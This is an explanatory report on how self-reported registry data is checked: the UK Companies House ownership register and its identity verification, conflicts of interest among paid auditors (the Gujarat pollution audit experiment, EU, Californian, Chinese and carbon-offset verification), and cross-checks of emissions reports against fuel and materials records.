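An error about one company can hide the owners of many others. In 2018, about 46,000 companies belonged to ownership chains that ended at a company with no declared owner. Even if each of them had named its immediate parent correctly, a reader following the chain would not have found an individual owner.

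### Why compliance can be high and misuse serious

A small number of companies can cause serious harm by misusing the register. Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group, identified 766 UK companies and partnerships that allegedly played a part in 52 large corruption and money-laundering cases worth nearly £80 billion. Even if all 766 had still existed in 2019, they would have made up fewer than one in 5,000 of the 4.1 million on the register. A random sample of 500 would have had about a 9% chance of including any of them. If an interviewer reached one, the company would probably repeat whatever it had told Companies House.

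Even if the survey had been able to detect every hidden owner and had found none, the result would still have been consistent with 0.6% of companies, or about 25,000, hiding their owners.

Companies can also avoid naming anyone and still count as compliant. PrivatBank, a Ukrainian bank, alleged in a UK court case that its former owners had taken about $1.7 billion from it through fraudulent loans to shell companies. The former owners denied this. Three UK companies allegedly received most of the money. In 2017, all three told Companies House that they had reason to believe they had no person with significant control (PSC). Two of them named a Ukrainian owner early in 2018.

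A company can also report by mistake that it has no PSC. When Jeremy Hunt, then a cabinet minister, set up a property company with his wife in 2017, the company reported that it had no PSC, although each of them held more than 25%. Hunt's spokesman blamed an error by his accountant.

### What Companies House can now do

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 let Companies House challenge filings. Companies House can reject a filing if it notices before publication that the information is wrong or misleading, for example when someone tries to set up a company at a stranger's home address and names a false owner.

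If the filing is already on the register, Companies House can send a formal query, which the company must answer. Depending on the answer, or if there is none, Companies House may correct the entry, add a public note, start a prosecution or dissolve the company by striking it off.

Companies House can also replace the stranger's address with its own. If the company doesn't supply a proper address, Companies House strikes it off. A faster strike-off procedure applies to companies registered on a false basis. While a case continues, Companies House can add a note to the company's public entry, for example to warn readers that the company failed to answer a query.

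These steps can end the misuse of an address or close a company without revealing the company's owner, who can then set up another one.

Identity verification is meant to make that harder. It became compulsory on 18 November 2025, and existing directors and PSCs had a year to comply. A person proves their identity online or through a registered agent, receives a personal code, and uses it to link themselves to each company they run or control. The founders of a new company can't register it until its directors have verified their identities, but its PSCs have until 14 days after registration to verify theirs.

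### Results to March 2026

By 31 March 2026, Companies House had issued 3.81 million personal codes, and it expected to verify 6–7 million people by November. Its *Third progress report* (2026) also counts the actions Companies House took under its other powers. The running totals in the table appear to start in March 2024, when those powers took effect.

| Action | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
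| Companies with compliance problems that Companies House acted on | About 158,000 | Year to 31 March 2026 |
| Registered office addresses removed | 151,000 | Running total |
| Officers' addresses removed | 119,000 | Running total |
| PSC addresses removed | 95,200 | Running total |
| Incorporation documents redacted | 77,900 | Running total |
| Other documents removed | 22,900 | Running total |
| Companies with a public note | 1,060 | Running total |
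| Companies put on the path to fast strike-off | 920 | Year to 31 March 2026 |

These figures can't be added together, because one false registration may involve a misused office address, a misused PSC address and a document that needs redacting. Most of the removals concern addresses. If a company gives a stranger's home as its owner's address, Companies House can remove the address without finding out whether the named owner is the real one.

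The removals measure how much work Companies House has done. They don't show how many errors remain, which depends on two numbers that nobody has measured:

errors remaining = errors at the start + new errors − errors removed

The number of false addresses removed from a register does not show how many remain. Removing 150,000 would leave 350,000 if the register started with 500,000, but only 10,000 if it started with 160,000. New false entries can also offset the removals. Three connected firms, since closed by the High Court, helped overseas clients register more than 11,000 UK companies, thousands of which had no real presence in the UK. A rise in removals could therefore mean that officials were catching a larger share of the errors or that companies were filing more of them.

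Random checks, like those that Advani and colleagues recommended for the overseas register, would give a direct estimate of the error rate, and repeating them each year would show whether the register was improving. But investigators can't always find the true owner, so the estimate could be too low.

Companies also changed their own entries around the time identity checks became compulsory. In the week before, Companies House accepted 15,300 changes to PSC details, 62% more than at the same time in 2024. Over the next four and a half months, it received 139,000 applications to dissolve companies, up 24%. Companies House suggests that the requirement prompted people to review their details, which would have corrected many outdated entries. But a hidden owner who had been using an invented name would also have needed to change the entry, perhaps to the name of a willing nominee.

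### Since the transition ended

*Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 88.1% of companies had met the verification requirements tied to their annual confirmation statement by 11 November 2026, a week before the transition ended. Another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement. The register holds about 5.5 million companies, so roughly 650,000 had not yet met the requirements.

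The 88.1% figure mainly covers directors, because companies use the confirmation statement to confirm that their directors have passed the check, while PSCs can have a separate deadline. Companies House had also verified 12.18 million appointments, but one person may hold several.

Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that the process led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate PSC addresses. These corrections are evidence that the checks improved some entries, but correcting a person's birth date or address doesn't confirm that they own the company.

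Companies House aims for every company to have complied with the identity verification rules, or to be moving towards compliance or enforcement, by the end of March 2027. It also plans to mark overdue verifications on the public register but has not set a start date. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that courts had already begun to convict directors who failed to verify their identities.

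### A real person may not be the real owner

The identity checks are meant to stop criminals from using fake or stolen identities to set up and control companies, according to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026). They test whether a person is real and is who they claim to be, but not whether that person controls the company.

Suppose a man agrees, for £500, to appear as the owner of a company that someone else controls. He passes the identity check with his own passport and links the code he receives to the company. His personal details are genuine, but the ownership entry is false. The register will show him as verified, which may make a bank or supplier more likely to believe the entry.

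Identity checks can still reduce the number of hidden owners. For example, if 600 companies hide their owners behind invented or stolen identities and 400 use nominees, a perfect check would stop the 600 from using false identities. If all 600 then disclosed their real owners, 400 companies would still have hidden owners. If half of the 600 switched to nominees instead, the total would be 700. In either case, the register could show every remaining nominee as verified.

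The government can reasonably argue that this would be progress. Investigators can question a real nominee, but not an invented one. The personal code also links each person's roles, which should make it easier to find someone who lends their name to hundreds of companies. If honest companies comply, officials can concentrate on the ones that don't, though in November that still left about 650,000 companies to search.

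Other evidence for the reforms is less direct. In a February 2026 survey for Companies House, 86% of businesses agreed that the reforms would make its data easier to trust. The survey measures confidence, which could rise even if criminals had switched to nominees. Companies House also cites an estimate that the corporate transparency gained by verifying every identity would be worth £210–400 million a year.

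In *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption welcomes the checks but doubts they will have much effect without strong enforcement. Most people on the register are probably honest, it argues, so a large number of verified identities may be weak evidence about the few who aren't. Through a freedom of information request, the group found that Companies House had sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance between November 2025 and May 2026. In May, 183,000 PSCs were in default. The group also notes that the government had set no timetable for extending the checks to limited partnerships, companies that serve as directors, or the officers of companies registered as owners. Someone who wants to avoid the check could use one of these structures.

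The number of letters is a poor measure of deliberate evasion. Companies House sent them during the transition, when many companies were filing under the new rules for the first time, and some recipients may only have been late.

Global Witness' *UK government's no questions asked approach to companies* recommends requiring proof of control, such as shareholder information, as well as identity checks. This would catch a company that named a director who owned no shares and had no other control. It would work less well against the man paid £500 if he also held the shares in his own name under a private agreement.

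Outside assessments may provide better evidence. The National Audit Office's *Reforms to Companies House*, a study of how well the organization is carrying out the changes, was still in progress in August 2026. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, is due to evaluate the UK in 2027.

### What banks' discrepancy reports add

Banks, accountants, lawyers and some other businesses have to find out who owns the companies they serve. Since 10 January 2020 they have also had to tell Companies House when their information about an owner differs from the register, according to a Companies House leaflet (2022). ICAEW's *Treasury clarifies PSC register discrepancies reporting* explains that this at first applied only when they took on a new client.

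Companies House investigates each report and, if the report is valid, asks the company to correct the entry. It tells the bank or other business the result but doesn't tell the company that someone made a report, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Essential corporate news* (2020).

These reports can provide evidence of who controls a company, which identity checks do not establish. If a company's register entry names a nominee, for example, a loan application may show the bank that someone else makes the company's decisions. Ordinary users of the register rarely have such evidence, and few can tell from the name alone that an owner is false. In 2017 and 2018, people viewed the register's ownership pages about 480,000 times a month, but Companies House received only about ten queries a month about PSC entries.

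A bank's records are only partly independent of the register. Banks told BEIS that they used the register to check what their customers said, and agents, who have to investigate their own clients, supplied most of the information on the register. If a company names the same false owner to its agent and its bank, the records will match. A company with no UK bank, accountant or lawyer may never have its register entry compared with other records.

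The number of discrepancy reports isn't enough to calculate an error rate. If banks send 500 reports after checking 10,000 companies, they disagree with the register in 5% of cases, but if they check 100,000, they disagree in only 0.5%. Officials would also need to know how often the banks were right. Since banks don't choose their customers at random, the result would apply only to the kinds of companies that banks check.

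Dun & Bradstreet, a business data provider, notes that companies historically had little obligation to correct their entries after Companies House wrote to them about a discrepancy. Companies House can now follow up a discrepancy report with a formal query that the company must answer, which makes a bank's evidence more useful.

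## Verifiers chosen and paid by the companies they check

A bank that reports a discrepancy to Companies House is checking a customer who pays it for other services. A third-party verifier is a private firm that checks a company's report. The company usually chooses the verifier, pays it for the check itself and decides whether to hire it again.

A verifier that rejects a report may lose the client, and other companies may hear that it is strict. If it approves a false report, it could lose its license, but only if somebody finds out. Suppose a verifier has 15 clients, each worth the same profit. It loses one client if it rejects a false report, and all 15 if it approves the report and gets caught. Approving the report is then more profitable if the chance of getting caught is below one in 15, or about 7%. The chance is probably much lower than that if nobody repeats the verifier's measurements.

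### Gujarat's audit market

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test a way to reduce this conflict of interest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The system already had safeguards when the experiment began. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could decertify auditors whose reports were inaccurate.

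Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most of them were textile plants, where making three visits and analyzing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

### What the experiment changed

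The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned plants to two groups, then used the same criteria in both to remove those that turned out not to need an audit. That left 233 plants under new rules and 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000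 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants still audited under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### Reports just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gas. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the rechecks found 59% of plants above it. Auditors had placed most readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

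| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates: auditor's reading at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: recheck at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: auditor reported compliance | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: recheck found compliance | 56% | 62% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. Auditors under the new rules overstated it by about 5 points, roughly 80% less.

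Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have run their filters harder on the day of the audit and cut back before the recheck. Part of the 29-point gap could therefore reflect a real but temporary drop in pollution. That part is unlikely to be large, because plants under the new rules also knew the dates and had at least as much reason to prepare.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants also faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, since the regulator usually reserved closure notices and power cuts for plants far above the limit.

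The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the estimated fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

### What the design can and cannot separate

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, the central fund or the rechecks would have achieved alone. But nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme, or simply from auditors having more money, which would have affected their work at both kinds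 of plant.

The evidence on two of the components is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through the first year. There was no such jump under the old rules. The bonus is the likely cause, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could also explain the jump. Audit firms with a recently rechecked client also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realized that those plants could be rechecked too.

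Duflo and colleagues argue that the components support one another. A flat fee doesn't stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor. Randomly assigning auditors does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Rechecks give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if a reputation for leniency still wins clients.

The result applies most directly to registries whose entries someone can measure again. A second team could sample the same chimney within two weeks, and an inspector could recount the chips in a data center if nobody had moved them since the first count. The result applies less well to ownership registers, where there is nothing to measure. A new verifier may also need months to learn the records of a complex site such as a refinery, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning verifiers to such sites for more than a year.

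The new rules also had no measurable effect on nonfiling. Between 26% and 36% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that they were required to submit one. Two years may be too short to show whether the people doing the rechecks would eventually collude with the auditors.

### Accredited verifiers in Europe and California

Operators in the EU ETS choose and pay their own verifiers, but a national accreditation body must have approved each one. The European Commission (2025) reports that 94 verifiers were accredited for installations in 2024. Accreditation bodies suspended one, in Romania, restricted the work two others could do, and expelled none. The Commission concludes that verifiers' compliance with the rules is high, but accreditation bodies would also suspend few verifiers if they rarely checked them closely.

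Some evidence suggests that oversight was once too light. The European Court of Auditors (2015) found significant weaknesses in how the system worked from 2008 to 2012. National authorities had not checked verifiers adequately or visited installations enough, according to a summary by Carbon Pulse, a carbon market news service. The findings are old, and because they concern supervision, they don't show how many verified reports were wrong.

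National authorities now supplement the verifiers' work. In 2024, 18 countries inspected installations on site. Authorities also made their own cautious emissions estimates for 62 installations, about 0.55% of the total, for example because the operator filed late or the verifier would not approve the report. Cases where a verifier's refusal led to such an estimate were therefore rare. This doesn't prove that verifiers are lenient, since they can insist that a client correct mistakes before they approve the report.

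California also lets companies choose their verifiers, but its greenhouse gas reporting regulation requires a company to change verifier after six consecutive years and wait three more before returning to the old one. Before starting work, a verifier must tell the state's Air Resources Board about its other business with the client. A firm that helped prepare a company's emissions report can't verify it.

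Rotation brings in a new verifier who may notice what the last one missed, and it limits how much future income a verifier can expect from one client. But the company still chooses the replacement, so a reputation for leniency still helps a verifier win clients. Gujarat's old rules had a stricter limit of three years, and false reports were common anyway. The experiment didn't test whether they would have been more common without the limit.

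### Why EPA does its own checks

EPA chose to check GHGRP reports itself instead of requiring outside verifiers. EPA's *How are emissions data verified?* (2018) explains that combining electronic review with a flexible program of site audits lets the agency target its effort and keep the data consistent. An earlier version, *How will emissions data be verified?*, adds that this approach was the best way to respond to comments about the importance of obtaining data for 2010, the program's first year.

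EPA also describes its approach as more accurate and impartial than self-certification with no verification, which is a weak baseline. The agency claims only "a number of advantages" over third-party verification for this type of federal program.

EPA's case for checking reports itself is still reasonable, because it has no clients to lose and can compare thousands of reports, which 94 separate verifiers cannot do. But its electronic checks can't detect a boiler that a company left out of its report, while a verifier walking around the site might notice it. Neither approach would have corrected the landfill reports that understated methane severalfold, because the operators had used permitted methods.

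### Falsified carbon data in China

In March 2022, China's environment ministry publicly accused four firms of faking carbon reports, according to Caixin's *Government Slams Carbon Emissions Trackers Over Data Fraud* (2022). The national carbon market had opened the previous July and covered only power companies. The ministry's charges included forging test reports, making false coal samples and writing distorted conclusions (Reuters, *China's environment ministry slams firms falsifying carbon data*), though not every charge applied to every firm (correction in Reuters, *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data*). S&P Global said the cases ranged from incompetence to active involvement in falsification.

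A false coal sample can lower a power station's reported emissions even if every later step of the calculation is correct, so a verifier who only reviews the paperwork would find nothing wrong.

Under Chinese national rules that took effect in February 2021, provincial authorities organize the verification of power companies' emissions reports and can hire technical firms to do it. The companies still hire their own consultants and laboratories. The Chinese cases therefore show that taking the choice of verifier away from the company isn't enough to ensure accurate reports if the verifier does careless work or the company's consultant has already falsified the evidence.

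The penalties were also small at first. Sustainable Investor reported that the maximum fine for false reporting under the 2021 rules was 30,000 yuan, although authorities could also cut the allowances of a company that failed to correct the problem. If allowances cost 50 yuan a tonne, a company could save the amount of the maximum fine by hiding 600 tonnes of emissions, which a large coal-fired power station can emit in an hour.

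In August 2023, China's highest court and top prosecutors issued a legal interpretation that made falsifying carbon data a crime, according to Caixin's *Falsifying Carbon Emissions Data Is Now a Crime in China* (2023). CGTN (2023), a state broadcaster, reported that the interpretation covers the agencies responsible for the fraud. Prosecutions alone can't show whether the interpretation made reports more accurate.

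### Paid identity checks in the UK

Companies House shares the work of checking identities with authorized corporate service providers, such as accountants and company formation agents. It reports that these providers had verified 783,000 people by 31 March 2026, about a fifth of the number of personal codes issued by then. Each provider must be based in the UK and supervised for compliance with anti-money-laundering rules, often by a professional body.

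The conflict of interest resembles the one in Gujarat. A provider that turns people away loses fees, and someone with a forged passport can try another provider. Companies House lists the use of complicit providers among the common ways people abuse the register. By the end of March 2026, 56 providers had ceased to be authorized and 74 were suspended. These numbers don't give a rate of bad checks, because the number of people each provider verified may vary widely.

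Identity checks would be easier to test than most audits. Companies House could ask a random sample of the people whom providers had verified to prove their identities again, this time directly to the registry. The share who failed or did not respond would give an estimate of the providers' error rate, though some honest people would also ignore the request.

### The dispute over carbon offset auditors

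A carbon offset is a credit for a tonne of emissions that a project, such as protecting a forest, supposedly prevented. Project developers choose and pay their own auditors, and a private registry then issues the credits. In July 2025, Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at EPA, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, published the editorial *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* in *Science*.

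*The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a Kleinman Center for Energy Policy interview, argues that auditors who reject many credits are unlikely to find more work, and that even honest auditors tend to interpret evidence in their client's favor without noticing. Experiments have found this bias in people who were only pretending to work for a client. In one study, making auditors explain their reasoning to a panel made the bias worse.

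Offsets leave unusually large room for this bias, because nobody can observe whether a forest would have survived without the project. No one in the market has a strong interest in a lower credit count either. Developers sell the credits, registries earn more when they issue more, and buyers want plenty of them at a low price. In the EU ETS, by contrast, the authority has no stake in low reported emissions and can check the fuel records.

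Giles and Coglianese also examined 95 projects that earlier research or Verra, the largest registry, had identified as seriously overstating their credits. Of the 33 auditors approved by Verra, 21, or about two-thirds, had carried out at least one of the 305 audits of these projects, according to replies to critics that REDD-Monitor reproduces in *Caveat emptor*. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) wrongly reports that two-thirds of the auditors who worked on the projects missed the flaws.

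The sample can't show how often audits fail, because it leaves out accurate projects and those that auditors stopped. Giles and Coglianese acknowledge that it isn't representative. They examined whether a few bad firms were responsible and concluded that the problem was wider. Verra replies in *Beyond the Headlines* that four auditors handled most of the project validations with known problems. Both statements can be true if the other 17 auditors each worked on only one or two of the projects.

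Verra adds that some overstatement came from a developer's alleged fraud, not from poor auditing. Giles and Coglianese respond that the cause is irrelevant, since auditors approved the credits anyway. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because an auditor whom the developer can't dismiss may be more willing to challenge a doubtful assumption and still miss a well-forged record.

Verra's main defense is its oversight of auditors. Auditors need accreditation, Verra's staff review every audit before it issues credits, and since 2024 it has scored auditors' performance. It suspended four auditors over 37 rice-growing projects, but accreditation and staff review had not kept those projects out.

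Verra also asks who else would pay for audits if developers didn't. In Gujarat, a central fund paid the auditors, but the researchers had raised that money for the study. A permanent scheme would need a levy on the companies or public money.

The auditors' trade association also rejected the study, as Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reported. According to REDD-Monitor's summary, the association replied that auditors only check whether a project followed the approved method, and that the program issuing the credits is responsible for them. If so, even a completely independent auditor would approve an inflated figure that came from a bad method. Better incentives for verifiers can reduce false reports and careless mistakes, but they can't correct the method itself.

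Auditors might report honestly to protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more, presumably because some plants wanted reports that others would believe. But this incentive wasn't enough to keep most reports there honest.

### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for the usual remedies is very uneven.

| Remedy | Best available evidence | Strength |
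|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled flat fees and rechecks together | Randomized experiment with 473 plants | Strong, but from one setting |
| Bonus for accuracy | Jump in reported pollution when Gujarat's bonus began | Moderate |
| Rechecks alone | Better reports from recently rechecked firms in Gujarat | Suggestive |
| Random assignment or pooled fees alone | No separate test in Gujarat | Mainly theoretical |
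| Rotation | Widespread false reports in Gujarat despite a three-year limit | Weak |
| Liability | Criminal liability in China since 2023, with no measured effect on accuracy | Weak |

Even the stronger remedies face practical objections. An expert group that included Verra and several auditing firms discussed many of these remedies in the *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) from ICVCM, which sets standards for carbon credits. The views are the participants' own. They considered fixed fees unsuitable for offsets, because a fee that covers a simple audit may be too low to staff a complex one. A regulator could address this by setting fees by the size and type of site. The group also noted that changing who pays doesn't remove every conflict of interest, which fits what happened in China.

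Participants wanted limits on how often the same firm and the same individual auditor could return to a client. They also proposed banning companies from changing auditors while problems from an audit remain unresolved. Otherwise, rotation could help a company escape a strict auditor.

The group pointed out that liability can be out of proportion to the fee. If a verifier charges €10,000 and misses 50,000 tonnes of emissions at €60 a tonne, the loss is €3 million, or 300 times the fee. Full liability might drive careful firms out of the market or make verification very expensive. A smaller penalty would be easier to bear but would deter false approvals only if the verifier expected to be caught.

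Random rechecks raise that chance, and they are useful even if verifiers don't change their behavior, because they measure how often verified reports are wrong. If 29% of approvals are false, a regulator could estimate that rate to within about six percentage points from 200 random rechecks. It could start with rechecks and use the results to decide whether it also needs to hire and pay verifiers itself.

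## Checking reports against fuel, energy and materials records

Random rechecks measure how often verified reports are wrong, but a team has to visit every site it checks. Officials can cross-check thousands of companies from a desk by comparing each report with a record that the reporter did not produce. For example, a coal supplier weighs each delivery because it wants payment for every tonne, while the power station doesn't want to pay for coal that never arrived. If the station later leaves some of that coal out of its emissions report, the supplier's invoices will still include it.

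### From tonnes of coal to tonnes of carbon dioxide

To compare coal deliveries with an emissions report, officials have to convert one into the other:

carbon dioxide = fuel burned × energy content × emission factor × share oxidized

Suppose a power station burns a million tonnes of coal in a year. Each tonne contains 25 gigajoules of energy, and each gigajoule produces 0.09 tonnes of carbon dioxide if all the carbon burns. About 1% of the carbon usually doesn't burn, according to *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets* (Ackerman and Sundquist, 2008). The station's emissions are therefore 1,000,000 × 25 × 0.09 × 0.99, or about 2.23 million tonnes. If the station reported 1.9 million tonnes, its figure would be about 15% too low.

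Whether that gap is suspicious depends on the accuracy of the calculation. When numbers are multiplied together, their independent percentage errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For one coal delivery, Quick (2014), in *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants*, put the errors at 0.25% for weighing, 1% for sampling, 1% for measuring energy content and 1.3% for the emission factor, which combine to about 1.9%. Over a year of 100 deliveries, the first three errors mostly cancel, but the error in the emission factor doesn't, because the same factor applies to all the coal. The yearly total is then uncertain by about 1.3%, plus any error in estimating how much coal is left in the stockpile. A 15% gap would be far too large for these errors to explain.

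### Fuel records against stack monitors

US power plants provide a large test of this method. Many measure the carbon dioxide in their stacks and report it to EPA, and also report the fuel they burn to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy. Because the same company supplies both figures, comparing them is better at detecting measurement errors than dishonesty. But a company that wanted to hide emissions would have to falsify both reports, and EIA can compare the coal a plant says it burned with the coal delivered to it and changes in its stockpile.

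Ackerman and Sundquist compared the two agencies' figures for 2,900 plants in 2004. EPA's combined total was higher for every group in the table. In the last column, a gap counts the same whichever agency's figure was higher, and small plants count as much as large ones.

| Plants | Number | Gap in combined total | Average gap at single plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil or gas, with stack monitors | 828 | 1.4% | 16.6% |
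| Coal, oil or gas, partly monitored | 285 | 9.9% | 24.4% |
| Coal, oil or gas, fuel data only | 1,535 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Biomass, waste and other fuels | 252 | 11.4% | 78.9% |
| All | 2,900 | 3.5% | 16.9% |

The first row is the real comparison of methods. For plants with no stack monitors, both agencies used the same fuel data, so even a perfect match would be little evidence of accuracy. The large gaps for biomass and waste come mostly from differences in accounting. EPA counted carbon dioxide from biomass as zero and left out 70% of the emissions from burning waste, while EIA apparently counted both in full. Ackerman and Sundquist could not explain the gaps at partly monitored plants.

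Quick avoided most of the accounting problems by studying only plants that burned almost nothing but coal and sold no heat. In 2009, stack measurements at these 210 plants averaged 0.7% below the fuel calculations. The two figures agreed to within 10.8% at about 95% of the plants.

Quick divided each plant's emissions by the electricity it generated to find out which method was less accurate. Real differences in efficiency between plants should affect both sets of figures equally, but the stack-based rates varied 30% more. Quick concluded that most of the disagreement came from the stack monitors. Earlier tests at unnamed plants were less clear. One suggested that the monitors were more accurate, and another found errors in both methods.

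A stack monitor calculates emissions by multiplying the concentration of carbon dioxide by the flow of gas. Operators calibrate the concentration reading every day with bottled gas of known composition, so its errors largely cancel over a year. They can't calibrate the flow reading this way, because nobody can supply a known volume of gas large enough to fill a power station's stack. Instead, they check the flow meter once or twice a year against a second measurement, which can also be wrong. The oldest approved method for this second measurement overestimates the flow when gas swirls or moves more slowly near the stack wall, and plants that relied on it alone reported more carbon dioxide than their fuel implied. Such biases explain less than half of the extra variation, and Quick did not identify what causes the rest.

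For coal plants, fuel records are probably the better source of yearly totals, while monitors show how emissions change from hour to hour. Quick estimated that laboratories could measure the carbon in every coal shipment to these plants for about $4.7 million a year. These measurements would remove the need for an emission factor and reduce the fuel method's average minimum error from 1.6% to 1.0%.

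The remaining scatter limits what a regulator can catch. If it investigated every plant whose stack figure was more than 10.8% below its fuel figure, it would wrongly suspect about five honest plants out of 210. It would catch about 95% of plants that under-reported their stack emissions by 20%, but only about one in seven of those that under-reported by 5%.

Later comparisons also found small gaps in the total and large ones at some plants. Arizona State University's *Power-plant data flawed, ASU team finds* (2016) describes a study that found a median gap below 3%, but monthly figures at a fifth of plants differed by 13% in either direction. In a third of states, the gap was more than 10% of the emissions cut required by the Clean Power Plan, a federal climate rule then being challenged in court. For example, if a state that emits 100 million tonnes has to cut 20 million, a gap of 2 million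 tonnes is 2% of its emissions but 10% of the cut.

Quick and Marland, in *Systematic Error and Uncertain Carbon Dioxide Emissions from USA Power Plants* (2019), tried to correct known errors in the data for 1,065 plants, such as missing generating units and unsuitable emission factors. They could not objectively correct the data for about 11% of the plants. Some of these still had gaps of more than 20%, because of problems such as missing units and misidentified plants.

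Some gaps persist for years. SACE's *Big Errors in Measuring Carbon Emissions from Power Plants* (2016), a blog post from a clean-energy advocacy group, compared the fuel use reported to each agency for two coal units from 2011 to 2014. The figure reported to EPA was always higher for the unit in Georgia, by 5–12%, and always lower for the one in North Carolina, by 9–15%. Averaging over several years would not remove such errors. A company that could choose which figure counted could also appear to cut emissions by switching to the lower one.

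### When inputs and outputs nearly cancel

Fuel records work well for checking reported carbon dioxide emissions, but a factory that puts a solvent into its products may release only a small fraction of the solvent it buys. A mass balance then estimates that small release by subtracting one large amount from another.

Suppose a factory measures 1,000 tonnes of solvent coming in and 990 tonnes leaving in products, each with an independent error of 1%. The errors are 10 tonnes and 9.9 tonnes, and they combine as follows:

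error in the release = √(10² + 9.9²) ≈ 14 tonnes

The estimated release is therefore 10 tonnes, give or take 14. The records are consistent with a true release of 20 tonnes or with no release at all. To estimate the release to within 10%, the factory would have to measure both amounts to within about 0.07%. If only 700 tonnes left in products, the estimated release with the same 1% errors would be 300 tonnes, give or take 12, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

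A bias shared by both measurements distorts the calculated release much less than independent errors do. If the factory weighs everything on one scale that reads 1% high, it will record 1,010 tonnes in and 999.9 tonnes out, and the calculated release of 10.1 tonnes will be only 1% too high.

*Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates*, a US National Research Council report, compares measured inputs and outputs at real chemical plants. At one plant that made 5 million pounds of ethylene a day, the two matched to within 1%, but this left 50,000 pounds a day unexplained. That was about 260 times the plant's estimated emissions of 191 pounds a day, which monitoring had confirmed. In another case, records from two plants showed 18,167,000 pounds of methyl compounds going in and 18,356,000 coming out. The extra 189,000 pounds would mean that the plants had negative emissions, whereas EPA's emission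 factors implied that they had released about 37,000 pounds.

The committee concluded that a mass balance can check a reported release only if someone has measured every quantity independently and the quantities are of similar size. Cleaning metal parts with solvent can meet the second condition, because most of the solvent evaporates. In the committee's hypothetical example, a lock maker buys 30,000 pounds, sends 2,000 away as waste and releases 28,000 to the air. Even if the waste figure is 10% wrong and the purchase figure 1% wrong, the estimated release is off by only about 1.3%. But if the lock maker calculated its reported release by subtracting waste from purchases, repeating the subtraction would check only its arithmetic.

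The change in a plant's coal stockpile is also calculated by subtracting one survey from another. Quick assumed that a 5% error in each survey leads to an error of about 7% in the change. But if the surveys show 100,000 tonnes and then 80,000, the combined error is about 6,400 tonnes, or 32% of the 20,000-tonne change. For a plant that burns 400,000 tonnes a year, that would add an error of 1.6% to the fuel calculation. Quick's minimum errors may therefore be too low for plants with large stockpiles, but the added error is too small to explain most of the larger gaps between fuel records and stack monitors.

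The problem was common in the Japanese factory survey that found errors of a factor of 10 or more. *Reliability of the Pollutant Release and Transfer Register Data*, by Oguchi, Okubo and colleagues, reports that in half of the cases where factories had used a mass balance, the amount released to air or sent to waste treatment was less than 1% of what the factory made or used. If a factory releases 0.1% of a chemical, independent errors of 1% in the amounts going in and out produce an error about 14 times the release. The researchers also judged about half of the data from direct measurement unreliable because, as Peng and colleagues report, factories had taken measurements too rarely.

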